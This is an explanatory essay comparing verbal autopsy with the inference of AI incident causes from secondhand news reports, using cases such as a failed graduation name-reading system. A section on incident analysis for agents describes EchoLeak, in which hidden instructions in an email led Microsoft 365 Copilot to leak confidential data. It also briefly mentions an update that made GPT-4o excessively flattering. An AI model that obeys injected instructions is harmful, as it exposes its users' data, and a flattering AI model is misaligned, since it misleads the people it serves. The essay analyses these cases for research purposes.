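# Inferring why deployed AI systems failed when only secondhand accounts exist

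## Finding a cause without examining what failed

When a deployed AI system causes harm, the records that would explain the failure usually stay with the company that built the system or the organisation that bought it. Everyone else works from secondhand accounts, such as news reports, by people who do not have the system's logs, code or settings. Analysts still want to learn from these accounts what went wrong and how often each kind of fault occurs. Public health researchers have faced a similar problem for decades with people who die at home, far from any doctor. They use verbal autopsy, which infers the cause of a death from a structured interview with relatives or carers. Researchers have tested the method on deaths whose cause they knew from better evidence.

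An outsider may have little evidence about why a system failed, as a graduation ceremony in Arizona shows. On 15 May 2026, Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, had an AI system announce its graduates, who scanned cards as they came to the stage. Wrong names came over the loudspeakers and some names were never read, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). Local television coverage, excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1503* (2026), adds that the names did not seem to match the people crossing the stage, and that the name at the bottom of the screen later stopped changing. The college's president told a booing crowd that a new AI system was reading the names. Graduates who wanted to could then walk again, with a human announcer. Phoenix New Times' *Glendale Community College used AI at graduation and it went horribly* reports that the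 college district declined to name the vendor and said the college was "actively reviewing the specifics of what occurred". The district does not seem to have published a finding since.

The audience could tell that the names did not match the graduates, but several different faults could have caused that. If the scanner missed one card, every later name might have come one person late. The file linking cards to names might have contained errors, or the display might have frozen and held up the queue behind it. In each of these cases the artificial voice, arguably the only AI in the system, could have worked perfectly. The coverage is therefore not enough to identify the technical cause, meaning a fault in the system's design, training, configuration or connections that contributed to the harm. It is also not enough to establish the size of the failure. Phoenix New Times wrote of "dozens"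 of unread names and about one hundred affected graduates, and quoted social media users who spoke of hundreds.

### Where reports of AI incidents go

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The definition includes "allegedly" because outsiders can seldom confirm that it did. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) left that qualifier out when it introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive modelled partly on aviation's accident records. The database's editors are now more cautious. Their title for the Glendale entry begins "Purported AI Name-Reading System Reportedly Skipped", which leaves open even whether the system was AI.

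Anyone can send the AIID a link to a published report through a web form. Editors review the submissions and group all reports of the same event under one number. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports when McGregor wrote. The variety was deliberate because people disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 numbers added in three months. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading those additions as a measure of how often harms occur. For instance, the batch contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton searched past local coverage there for them.

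The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard the irrelevant groups and sort the rest into incidents and hazards, and another model writes a title, summary and labels from three of the articles in each group. The OECD gives two different figures for how many events this process finds a day, about 10 and about 30.

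The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Four days is long enough to capture the peak of press coverage but too short for finding causes, because an investigation that takes months will report long after the window closes.

A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies), also draws largely on published reports. Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management, began it as a public list.

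None of this identifies the fault at Glendale. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Name-Reading System Malfunctions at Arizona Graduation Ceremony* (2026) describes the system as "skipping and mispronouncing names", but Phoenix New Times doesn't mention mispronunciation. Wherever it came from, the detail matters because a mispronounced name suggests a fault in the voice software, while a skipped one more naturally suggests a fault in the scanner or the queue. The AIID entry carries a machine-assigned label, "Lack of capability or robustness", which would fit almost any malfunction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also uses language models to classify 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity. The team has spot-checked the results but says it has not completed a systematic validation study.

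### How a verbal autopsy is done

About 55 million people die each year, some 45 million of them in low- and middle-income countries. *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies* (Jha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that most of those 45 million die at home without medical attention, and nobody assigns a cause. Health ministries cannot wait until every death happens within reach of a hospital to learn whether malaria or heart disease kills more of their citizens. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicians in Asia and Africa were questioning carers about how patients had died. By 2006, researchers in 13 countries were using as many as 18 different questionnaires, according to *Estimating causes of death where there is no medical certification* (Chandramohan, Fottrell and colleagues, 2022). The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first standard for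 deaths at all ages in 2007.

The work starts when an interviewer, often a layperson with some training, visits the household. Jha and colleagues sent 24 such interviewers to 117 Indian villages, where they asked about more than 9,000 deaths. The interviewer should question whoever mainly cared for the deceased at the end. *Ascertaining cause of mortality among middle-aged and older persons*, a study of older people in China, notes that even this person may not know everything about the deceased's health.

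The wait between a death and the interview varies widely. The usual advice is to allow time for mourning, but it doesn't specify how long. *Mortality Surveillance Methods to Identify and Characterize Deaths* reports that CHAMPS, a network that investigates child deaths in Africa and Bangladesh, aims for two to four weeks. In *Causes and risk factors for deaths in young infants in South Asia*, a study of infant deaths, interviewers came after twelve months on average. In the Indian villages, the average wait was 3.2 years.

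The delay between a death and the interview can change which cause is assigned, though the evidence is mixed. *Does recall time matter in verbal autopsies?* examined deaths in Nairobi, where the delay ranged from one day to 3,001 days, with a median of 92. The odds that a death was attributed to HIV/AIDS were 24% higher when the interview took place four to six months after the death than when it took place one to three months after. In rural South Africa, *Effects of recall time on cause-of-death findings using verbal autopsy* compared interviews held in the first six months after a death with those held in the next six, and found a clear difference in the share of deaths for only three broad groups of causes.

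The interview has two parts. The current WHO questionnaire begins with an open narrative, in which the respondent describes the illness or accident without prompting. Closed questions about signs and symptoms follow, mostly with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the person had a fever, how long it lasted and whether they coughed. Chandramohan and colleagues count 80 items for a newborn, 133 for a child and 179 for an adult, and the form skips those that earlier answers have made irrelevant. An adult interview with the previous version took about half an hour. WHO is still revising the questionnaire, and the latest version listed by WHO (2026) dates from 1 September.

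The coder, not the interviewer, decides what the person died of. The coder is a person or program that reads the account and assigns a cause. Under WHO's 2007 procedure, three physicians read each interview separately, and a cause was accepted if at least two of them chose it. In the physician arm of their trial, Jha and colleagues gave each death to two physicians, who worked independently and then reconciled their differences, with a senior colleague to break any deadlock. Programs are used instead mainly because physician coding takes up a lot of doctors' time in countries that have few doctors. The most widely used program, InterVA, takes experts' estimates of how often each symptom accompanies each cause and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each cause from the symptoms the family reported. The coder picks from a fixed list, which has 64 distinct causes in the 2022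 standard. Deaths that fit nothing specific go into residual categories such as "other" or "indeterminate".

### From an event to a tally

The stages between an AI failure and an incident statistic are the same as those between a death and a mortality table.

| Stage | Death at home | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A person dies with no doctor present | A system fails in use |
| Witness | Relative or carer | User, bystander, employee or spokesperson |
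| Person who asks | Interviewer with a fixed questionnaire | Journalist with questions of their own |
| Coder | Physician or program | Database editor, researcher or language model |
| Cause | An entry on a fixed list, such as malaria | A technical cause, or only a broad label |
| Tally | Share of deaths due to each cause | Share of recorded incidents due to each cause |

No published study appears to have tested this analogy directly, so accuracy figures for deaths can't yet be applied to AI incidents. Verbal autopsy interviewers put the same hundred-odd questions to every witness. Journalists don't, so a detail missing from a news report may mean that it did not happen or that nobody asked about it. A news report is closer to the open narrative on its own, which most verbal autopsy programs don't use. Of the six programs that Jha and colleagues tried, only one used the narrative, and it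 only counted words.

### One case and the share of all cases

Coders can attempt two different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. They can name the cause of a single death or incident. Or they can estimate cause fractions, the share of all deaths or incidents due to each cause. (For deaths the technical term is the cause-specific mortality fraction, or CSMF.)

In a hypothetical district, 50 people die of malaria and 50 of pneumonia, and a coder mistakes one in five of each for the other. The coder records ten malaria deaths as pneumonia and ten pneumonia deaths as malaria, so the totals are correct even though 20 of the 100 deaths have the wrong cause. In a second district, with 80 malaria deaths and 20 pneumonia deaths, the same error rate leads the coder to record 16 malaria deaths as pneumonia and four pneumonia deaths as malaria. The totals are then 68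 and 32, which makes malaria's share 12 percentage points too low.

Public health officials mostly want to know what fraction of deaths each cause accounts for, so that a ministry can decide where to spend. Jha and colleagues designed their trial around these fractions, and noted that two methods could produce the same distribution of causes while coding some deaths differently. With AI incidents, both the individual causes and the fractions matter. The next college to hire a name-reading system needs to know what went wrong at Glendale. A regulator deciding which faults to write rules about needs to know what fraction of failures each fault causes, which depends on the total number of failures. The Indian surveyors went to every household in their villages and asked about every death in the previous five years. Nobody has a comparable list of AI failures, because the existing lists include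 only those that reached the press and then a database.

For either task, measuring a coder's accuracy requires knowing the right answer. Byass, Herbst and colleagues compared InterVA with physicians on 54,182 deaths from Africa and Asia. At one site in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, the physicians attributed 45% of deaths to HIV/AIDS and 7% to tuberculosis of the lungs, while InterVA attributed 19% and 36%. The combined totals for the two diseases were close, at 53% and 55%, but a clinic ordering drugs would want to know which split to believe. Byass and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot prove that either method is correct. Agreement between two coders does not prove accuracy either, because both may be wrong in the same way.

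A reference cause, often called the gold standard, settles such a dispute because it is established by better evidence than the account. For some of the deaths it investigates, CHAMPS takes tissue samples, and a panel of experts determines the cause. Researchers can then compare the panel's finding with the cause a program inferred from the interview. The panel's finding is not fully independent of the interview, since the panel also sees the family's answers, though not the program's conclusion.

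A reference cause for an AI incident would have to come from someone who had examined the system or its records. At Glendale, that probably means the log of card scans and the file that matched cards to names. Until someone publishes their contents, no outsider can check whether a coder's label for the incident is correct.

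## What news reports say about AI failures and what they leave out

Coders without access to a system's records depend on what journalists published. *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014), one of the largest studies of such coverage, collected 386,381 articles from 1980 to 2012 that contained the word "glitch". A program grouped the articles into 58,577 stories, and the researchers spent about 1,000 hours reading 6,705 of them. They recorded the industry and the consequences but did not try to extract causes. After some practice, they agreed perfectly on which stories reported a death or an injury. They avoided the words "failure", "fault" and "error" because these refer to "details that few journalists can observe".

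Ko and colleagues add, in a single sentence of their introduction, that journalists tend to speculate about the causes of software problems and report little about the technical and human ones. The study they cite looked at how two newspapers and the BBC's website covered one accident, the crash of an Air France Concorde. The claim is plausible for AI failures too, but they do not test it with their own data.

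### Extracting causes with a language model

Ten years later, a group at Purdue University did try to identify causes from news reports. In *FAIL*, Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues (2024) built an automated pipeline around GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that newer models have long since surpassed. The pipeline covers all kinds of software failures, not just AI failures such as crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

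The pipeline searched Google News for 13 terms, such as "software bug", in 11 outlets including the BBC, Reuters and Wired. It found 137,427 articles from 2010 to 2022 and could download 121,941 of them. GPT-3.5 classified 6,553 of these as being about a software failure (the paper's year-by-year counts add up to 6,353) and 4,184 as having enough detail to analyse. The pipeline then merged articles about the same event, which left 2,457 incidents, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one. The run cost $590, or about 25 cents per incident.

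More than a third of the articles about failures therefore contained too little information to analyse. Of the remaining incidents, 81% had only one article, so there was no second account to check it against. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 150 articles. But an incident with many articles was not necessarily well documented, because the pipeline sometimes grouped articles about different incidents. Many of the 75 articles in its record of an attack on Sony's PlayStation network were about other cyberattacks.

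Two computing students analysed 31 incidents by hand to test how well GPT-3.5 read the articles. Each first listed the relevant facts alone, and the two then discussed their lists until they agreed on a single list. The researchers compared the model's answers with that list.

| Type of fact | Facts on the agreed list | Share both students had found alone | Share GPT-3.5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
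| Time of the failure | 27 | 100% | 93% |
| System that failed | 41 | 71% | 100% |
| Impacts | 93 | 54% | 90% |
| Software causes | 55 | 58% | 89% |
| Other causes | 47 | 40% | 68% |

Before the two students talked, they had found only about 32 of the same 55 software causes, and about 19 of the same 47 other causes, such as management failings. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suspect that news articles concentrate on visible impacts and neglect unseen causes. Their figures only partly support this, since the students overlapped slightly less on impacts than on software causes. Picking facts out of news stories seems difficult in general, and non-software causes are the most difficult to identify.

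GPT-3.5 did not invent any causes in this test, but it did present some true details from the articles as causes without good grounds. For non-software causes, the number of these errors equaled 13% of the number of causes on the agreed list. The model also found relevant causes that both students had missed, equal to another 45% of the list, so the list did not include every cause in the articles.

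### Finding what an article says is not finding what happened

The 89% means that GPT-3.5 found most of the software causes that two students had found in the same articles. If an article blamed the wrong component, the students would have listed that component, and the model's matching answer would have counted as correct. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their database records causes as the articles give them. In verbal autopsy terms, they measured agreement between coders and had no reference causes.

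Suppose, for illustration, that articles gave the right cause for 60% of incidents. A model that picked up 89% of the causes in the articles would then report the right cause for about 53% of incidents (0.60 × 0.89). Even a model that picked up every cause in the articles would be right for only 60%. FAIL measured the 89% but not the 60%, and a better language model can improve only the 89%.

An extracted cause can also be correct but of little use. One FAIL record concerns parking machines in Worcester, England, which overcharged an estimated 1,500 drivers. The record gives the software cause as a bug introduced in a recent upgrade. That may well be true, but other operators can learn from it only when the fault appeared, not what it was. From two articles, GPT-3.5 also listed developer negligence as a contributing cause. Across the whole database, it attributed 65% of incidents at least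 partly to incompetence in development. News reports probably don't contain enough evidence to support such judgments.

Later projects have collected far more news, but none seems to have repeated FAIL's test of causes on a larger scale. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 reports, mostly from Chinese and English news, into 54,386 incidents. Only 30% of those incidents rest on one report, compared with 81% in FAIL, probably because FAIL searched just 11 outlets. More reports make it more likely that at least one gives the cause, but outlets often run the same agency story, so five reports may have only one source.

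RiskNet has a language model write a cause for each event, but the pipeline uses these causes to match reports to each other. Zhang and colleagues tested "causal" labels for whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Their best models got 82%, 79% and 94% of these right, respectively. None of the three labels identifies a technical cause. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) covers only the merging step, matching new reports to incidents already in the AIID. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

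Operators' own accounts ought to be more informative than news reports. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,087 public incident reports from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Language models extracted basic facts, such as the service affected and the start time, with 75% to 95% accuracy. But the three companies publish different amounts of detail, and Chu and colleagues extracted root causes only from Microsoft's 127 reports.

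### Who supplies the explanation

Journalists seldom see a fault themselves, so the explanation in an article usually comes from a source. Its reliability depends partly on what that source could have known and what they stood to gain.

The company that built or runs the system can know the most about a failure because it has the logs and the code, but it also has the most to lose. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AIID, whose editors had tagged 163 reports as responses from those responsible. Only five of these reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none of the five explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

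More often, a spokesperson had answered a journalist's or regulator's question, and the answer frequently blamed somebody else. In one case, a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers were able to tailor the model. Bad configuration could be the real explanation, since it can make a tool fail even if the underlying model is sound. But a developer with a bad model would also want people to believe this, and an outsider can't tell from the quotation alone which explanation is right.

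Research on how companies communicate in a crisis offers some help with interpreting such statements. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory that sorts public responses into denying a problem (which includes finding a scapegoat), playing it down, and making amends. According to the theory, a company's choice depends on how much responsibility people assign to it. It seems reasonable to give more weight to a company's account when it admits a fault in its own product than when it blames a user. Even then, a company whose product had several faults may admit only the least embarrassing one.

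Police officers can examine a crash scene and question witnesses, but they usually need the manufacturer's help to find out what the software detected. Their job is to establish whether someone broke the law, so they may concentrate on the driver. In other incidents, the police were using the system themselves. Richards and colleagues looked at cases in which a government body harmed the public with a system that someone else had developed, and about a third involved police forces. One example is ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound. A police spokesperson who explains a wrongful arrest involving one of these systems is also defending the force's decision to use it.

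Plaintiffs know their injuries in detail, and their lawyers can hire experts. But lawyers generally write the first complaint before seeing the defendant's internal documents, and they word it to fit a legal claim such as defective design. The cause given in a complaint is therefore an allegation, and winning money may depend on it. Plaintiffs can learn much more later if a court orders the company to hand over its records. The press is likely to feature their version prominently because court filings are public. Popchanovska and colleagues expect news coverage to over-report lawsuits and fines compared with technical fixes, which companies make in private.

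A user of the system is in much the same position as a relative in a verbal autopsy. Users can describe what they typed and what came back, often with screenshots, but they cannot see whether a wrong answer came from the model, a document it retrieved or a setting the operator chose. Some have reason to leave out their own part, or to exaggerate to get a refund or an audience. A journalist may simply print the user's diagnosis, whereas a verbal autopsy leaves the diagnosis to the coder.

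Outside experts quoted in news reports know how similar systems tend to fail but have usually not examined the one that failed. Their explanation is an informed guess based on the most common cause, and being quoted may publicise their research or company. Their guesses can distort counts of causes across many incidents as well as accounts of single ones. Suppose experts believe most chatbot errors come from poor training data and tell journalists so after each incident. A researcher who counts the causes given in the resulting articles will find that poor training data is very common, but the count will only reflect what the experts already believed.

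A coder therefore needs to track who gave each explanation. One FAIL record concerns a Missouri state website that exposed the Social Security numbers of about 100,000 school employees. The site had encoded the numbers but not encrypted them, so they were fairly easy to read. The state's governor blamed the journalist and the newspaper that had reported the flaw. The record's field for the responsible organisation lists the education department that ran the site, followed by the governor's accusation. GPT-3.5 attributed the accusation to the governor, but a program that counted the entries in this field could easily count the newspaper as responsible.

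Newer models still sometimes lose this kind of information. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract statements about how organisations had responded to AI incidents, then used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare 375 of them with the original articles. Claude rated 86.7% as faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution. The test did not cover causes, where the same mistake would turn "the company blames a faulty update" into "a faulty update".

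### Facts that are unavailable and facts that are unattainable

Even careful reporting cannot always establish why a system failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A fact is unavailable if the person reporting or collecting the incident has no access to it. For example, only the developer may be able to inspect a system's configuration. A fact is unattainable if nobody can establish it any more, perhaps because the system never recorded its inputs and outputs or because someone destroyed the logs.

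The same distinction applies to deaths. If a clinic has the deceased's HIV test on file, the result is unavailable to an interviewer who speaks only to the family. If the deceased was never tested, the result is probably unattainable. At Glendale, the log of card scans is unavailable if the vendor kept it, and unattainable if the vendor deleted it or the software never made one. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is true.

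Facts that are merely unavailable can still come out, for instance through a lawsuit or a law that requires companies to report incidents. Paeth and colleagues warn that some information will be missing even where reporting is mandatory. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing reporting schemes also do not systematically record the kinds of information needed to identify causes.

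Paeth and colleagues also suggest that causation can be impossible to establish. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently, and nobody can observe that alternative. Still, their view may be too pessimistic in practice. Engineers who have the software and its original input can often rerun it with one thing changed and see whether the error disappears, which is good evidence of the cause, though not proof. This test works less well for a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question, or for a system that its operator has since updated. Outsiders who have only a news report can't run it at all.

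Missing details can also make different failures look the same. The AIID has many entries for crashes involving the same models of car. Paeth and colleagues note that one car may brake unexpectedly while another misreads a stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell these crashes apart. A coder would then probably have to give them all the same label.

### Which failures reach the news

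The press is more likely to report some kinds of failure than others, so the share of failures attributed to each cause could be wrong even if every article gave the right cause and every coder recorded it correctly. Suppose that in one year chatbots that make up facts cause 100 failures and broken data feeds cause another 100. If journalists report 30 of the chatbot failures, which make good stories, and 10 of the data failures, chatbots will account for 30 of the 40 reported incidents, or 75%, when their true share is 50%.

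If a kind of failure makes up a share *p* of all failures, and the press is *k* times as likely to report it as any other failure, its share of the reported incidents is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). The results for *k* = 3 are as follows.

| True share | Share among reported incidents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% |

If chatbot failures are three times as likely to be reported as data failures, they will look like the more common kind even when their true share is only between 25% and 50%. Collecting more articles does not help as long as that ratio stays the same. If the two kinds are equally common, for example, a collection of 400 reported failures will still contain about 300 chatbot failures, or 75%. An analyst who knew the ratio could work out the true share, but to find the ratio, someone would have to count the failures that nobody reported.

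Reporting rates probably vary with the cause of the failure. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising or controversial incidents, and that harms which nobody has yet investigated or described well are likely to be missing. A customer insulted by a chatbot will notice, but someone marked down by a scoring system because of an error in its data may never find out that a computer was involved. Organisations also differ in how much they have to disclose. Ko and colleagues suggest that journalists may mostly see problems at governments and listed companies, which have a duty to be open, while private organisations may be getting better at hiding theirs.

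The way researchers search for articles also affects which failures they find. Ko and colleagues searched for "glitch" in thousands of publications, including small trade magazines, and warned that stories about security tend not to use that word. FAIL used 11 large outlets, and "hack" was one of its two most productive search terms. About half of the stories in the earlier study reported none of the serious consequences the researchers looked for, compared with 5% in FAIL. The share with losses of money, goods or data was 12.5% in the earlier study and 66% in FAIL. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues conclude that software failures became more severe. They may be right, but much of the apparent change could come from the search, because hacking stories often involve stolen data, which counts as a loss of property.

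Incident databases add another stage of selection, because someone has to submit each report. A few people have each submitted hundreds of reports to the AIID, almost all in English. One of these submitters told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received, and an even poorer measure of how serious it was.

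Journalists' interests also change over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, and reports about generative AI increased sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Some of this must reflect changes in which systems people were using. But a shift in journalists' attention could produce a trend by itself. If journalists lost their special interest in chatbots, so that *k* fell from 3 to 1, the chatbot share in the example above would drop from 75% to 50% even if the failures stayed the same.

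## Deciding what counts as the technical cause

Two coders can read the same article, name different causes and both be right. At Glendale, one might blame the scanner that missed a card, and the other the software that never checked for missed cards. Measuring a coder's accuracy therefore requires a set list of possible causes and a rule for choosing among them, both of which death statistics have long had.

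### The underlying cause of a death

Suppose a woman trips on a carpet, breaks her hip and dies of pneumonia caused by the fracture. The fall, the fracture and the pneumonia all contributed, but the main mortality tables count her only once. An international conference agreed in 1948 to count the underlying cause, according to WHO's *Cause of death*. This is the disease that started the chain of events ending in death or, if the person died of an injury, the accident or violence that caused it. The tables therefore attribute her death to the fall. The rule has a practical purpose, because preventing the fall would also have prevented the fracture and the pneumonia.

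The doctor who certifies a death writes this chain on a standard form. Part 1 has four lines, with the final condition at the top and each condition's cause on the line below it. Part 2 lists other contributing conditions. A coder, often a computer program, then applies the rules in WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the current international classification of diseases. If the condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it, the coder provisionally selects it. Otherwise, the coder looks for the first chain on the form that leads to the final condition and selects the start of that chain. If there is no such chain, the coder selects the final condition. Later steps can change the choice, for example when it is too vague. If a doctor writes "respiratory failure" in Part 1 and a blocked intestinal artery in Part 2, the coder selects the blocked artery instead.

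These rules select a cause even when the medical facts don't determine one. In one of WHO's examples, a patient with pneumonia also had a hip fracture from a fall and heart failure from diseased coronary arteries. The chain starts with the fall if the doctor writes the fracture before the heart failure, and with the diseased arteries if the doctor writes the heart failure first. The American manual, CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), describes the selection rules as "somewhat arbitrary" and advises coders to ask the doctor where they can.

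WHO nevertheless tells countries to follow the rules even where they look medically wrong, because a country that corrected them alone could no longer compare its figures with anyone else's. Comparable counts are the main benefit of the rule. They still depend on how doctors fill in the form. In the 1930s, 72% of death certificates in New York listed more than one cause, compared with 35% in Arizona, according to *What do people die from?*

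Counting only the underlying cause leaves most of what doctors write out of the main tables. Ukolova (2025), in *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate*, calculates that it means ignoring nearly 70% of the recorded conditions in the United States and nearly 74% in Czechia. Some diseases almost disappear from the tables. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, found that high blood pressure was involved in 12.8% of deaths from 2015 to 2017 and was the fourth most frequently mentioned cause, but was not among the 20 leading underlying causes.

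Verbal autopsy follows the same convention because it aims to find a probable underlying cause. A coder who identifies the woman's pneumonia but misses the fall has therefore given the wrong answer.

### AI researchers choose their own rules

No equivalent convention exists for AI failures. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC using a list of 14 "failure modes". It records every technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", meaning the issues closest to it. This rule is nearly the reverse of the one for deaths, and would attribute the woman's death to pneumonia.

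When someone submitted a court document citing cases that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues recorded both the invention ("hallucination") and the user's failure to check it ("improper use"). Choosing where the chain of causes started would be harder, because it might begin with the invented case, the user's decision to rely on a chatbot, or the training that left the chatbot prone to inventing things. The causes of a death can also be traced further back, for example by asking why the carpet was loose, but mortality coders can stop at the earliest event on the certificate, whereas a news article has no agreed stopping point.

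### System, context and behaviour

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) offers a more systematic way to look for the causes of failures in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. The paper borrows from methods used to investigate human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into three categories and lists the records an investigator would need to test each one.

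| Category | What it covers | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to users and tools (scaffolding) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | User prompts, web pages or emails the agent read, tool versions and errors |
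| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues (2025) group the records into three kinds. Activity logs hold what went into and came out of each component. System documentation and access let investigators see how the developer built and changed the system, and sometimes rerun it. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what state it was in at the time. News reports rarely contain any of this, and the records may not last. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an outsider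 who learned of a failure two months later might have been too late to get them.

Even complete records may not reveal the technical cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

### One leak with several causes

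Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that could read its user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

One explanation, a system factor, is that Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop the data from leaving. Better filters would address this. A contextual explanation is that strangers could put text into an inbox that Copilot read. The remedy would then be to restrict what Copilot reads, or which confidential files it can open while reading outside email. The model probably also made a cognitive error by treating text in an email as instructions. Its developer could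 train it to prioritize the user's instructions over any it finds in a document.

All three explanations can be true at once, and different people can act on them. A company using Copilot might be able to restrict the tool's access to files, but only the developer can retrain the model. Ezell and colleagues cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

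If 100 such leaks happened in a year, a coder who always chose the system factor would attribute all 100 to missing filters, while one who always chose the contextual factor would attribute all 100 to malicious emails. Neither would have made a mistake, but a regulator might require filters after reading the first coder's report and pursue attackers after reading the second's.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

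Even when investigators can test whether a harm would have happened anyway, they can compare what happened with having no system or with having a system that worked, and the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a hospital's warning tool fails to detect a patient's sepsis and the patient dies. If the doctors would also have missed the sepsis without the tool, introducing it did not cause the death. But the tool's fault did cause the death if a working tool would have alerted the doctors in time to save the patient. An investigator needs the comparison with a working tool to find the technical cause, while someone deciding whether hospitals should buy such tools also needs the comparison with no tool.

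The test can also assign shares that total more than 100% when harms have several causes. Li and colleagues judged that the fake court citations did harm only because the chatbot made them up and the user failed to check them. Epidemiologists represent such causes as slices of a pie, and the outcome occurs only when every slice is present. If 100 incidents all had these two causes, a more reliable chatbot would have prevented all 100, and so would more careful users. Each cause would therefore account for 100% of the incidents, for a total of 200%.

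Bishop and colleagues avoided this problem for deaths by assigning half of each death to the underlying cause and dividing the other half equally among the contributing conditions in Part 2, so the shares add up to 100%. Under this method, the death rate for high blood pressure rose from 2.2 to 12.5 per 100,000. The weights are a convention, though, and nobody measured how much high blood pressure contributed to each death.

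The opposite problem arises when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the failure. At Glendale, the scanner might have missed a graduate's card while the file also had the wrong name for her. Fixing either one alone would still have left her name unread, so the test implies that neither fault was a cause. An investigator who found one fault might reasonably stop looking, and the other would cause the same problem next year.

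### Harms without a technical fault

Some AI systems cause harm while working as their developers intended. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents (40%), many of which involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). A voice generator that produces a convincing imitation for a fraudster has not malfunctioned. Paeth and colleagues note that such incidents fall outside the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, a scheme for coding technical causes in the AIID.

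Including or excluding the cases of malicious use changes every other cause's share. Hallucination appears in 56 of the 499 incidents, or 11%. If none of those 56 also involved malicious use, leaving out the malicious cases would raise hallucination's share to 19% (56 of 301). Coders who classify deaths face a similar problem, and they can record an assault as the underlying cause even though it is not a disease. A list of AI causes could likewise include "misuse, no fault found".

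If an image generator makes sexual pictures of a real person on request, one coder classifying the incident may blame the user, and another may blame the developer for not blocking such requests. Coders will agree only if someone has specified what the system should have prevented. The developer's published policy could serve as the standard, but it is a weak one, because a developer that promised nothing would never be at fault by that standard.

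### Investigators find what they look for

The choice of method can also affect which causes an investigator notices. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They concluded that the causes investigators found reflected each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. Organisations then typically tried to fix those causes. The study analysed manuals, so it does not show how much two teams' findings would differ if they investigated the same accident with different methods.

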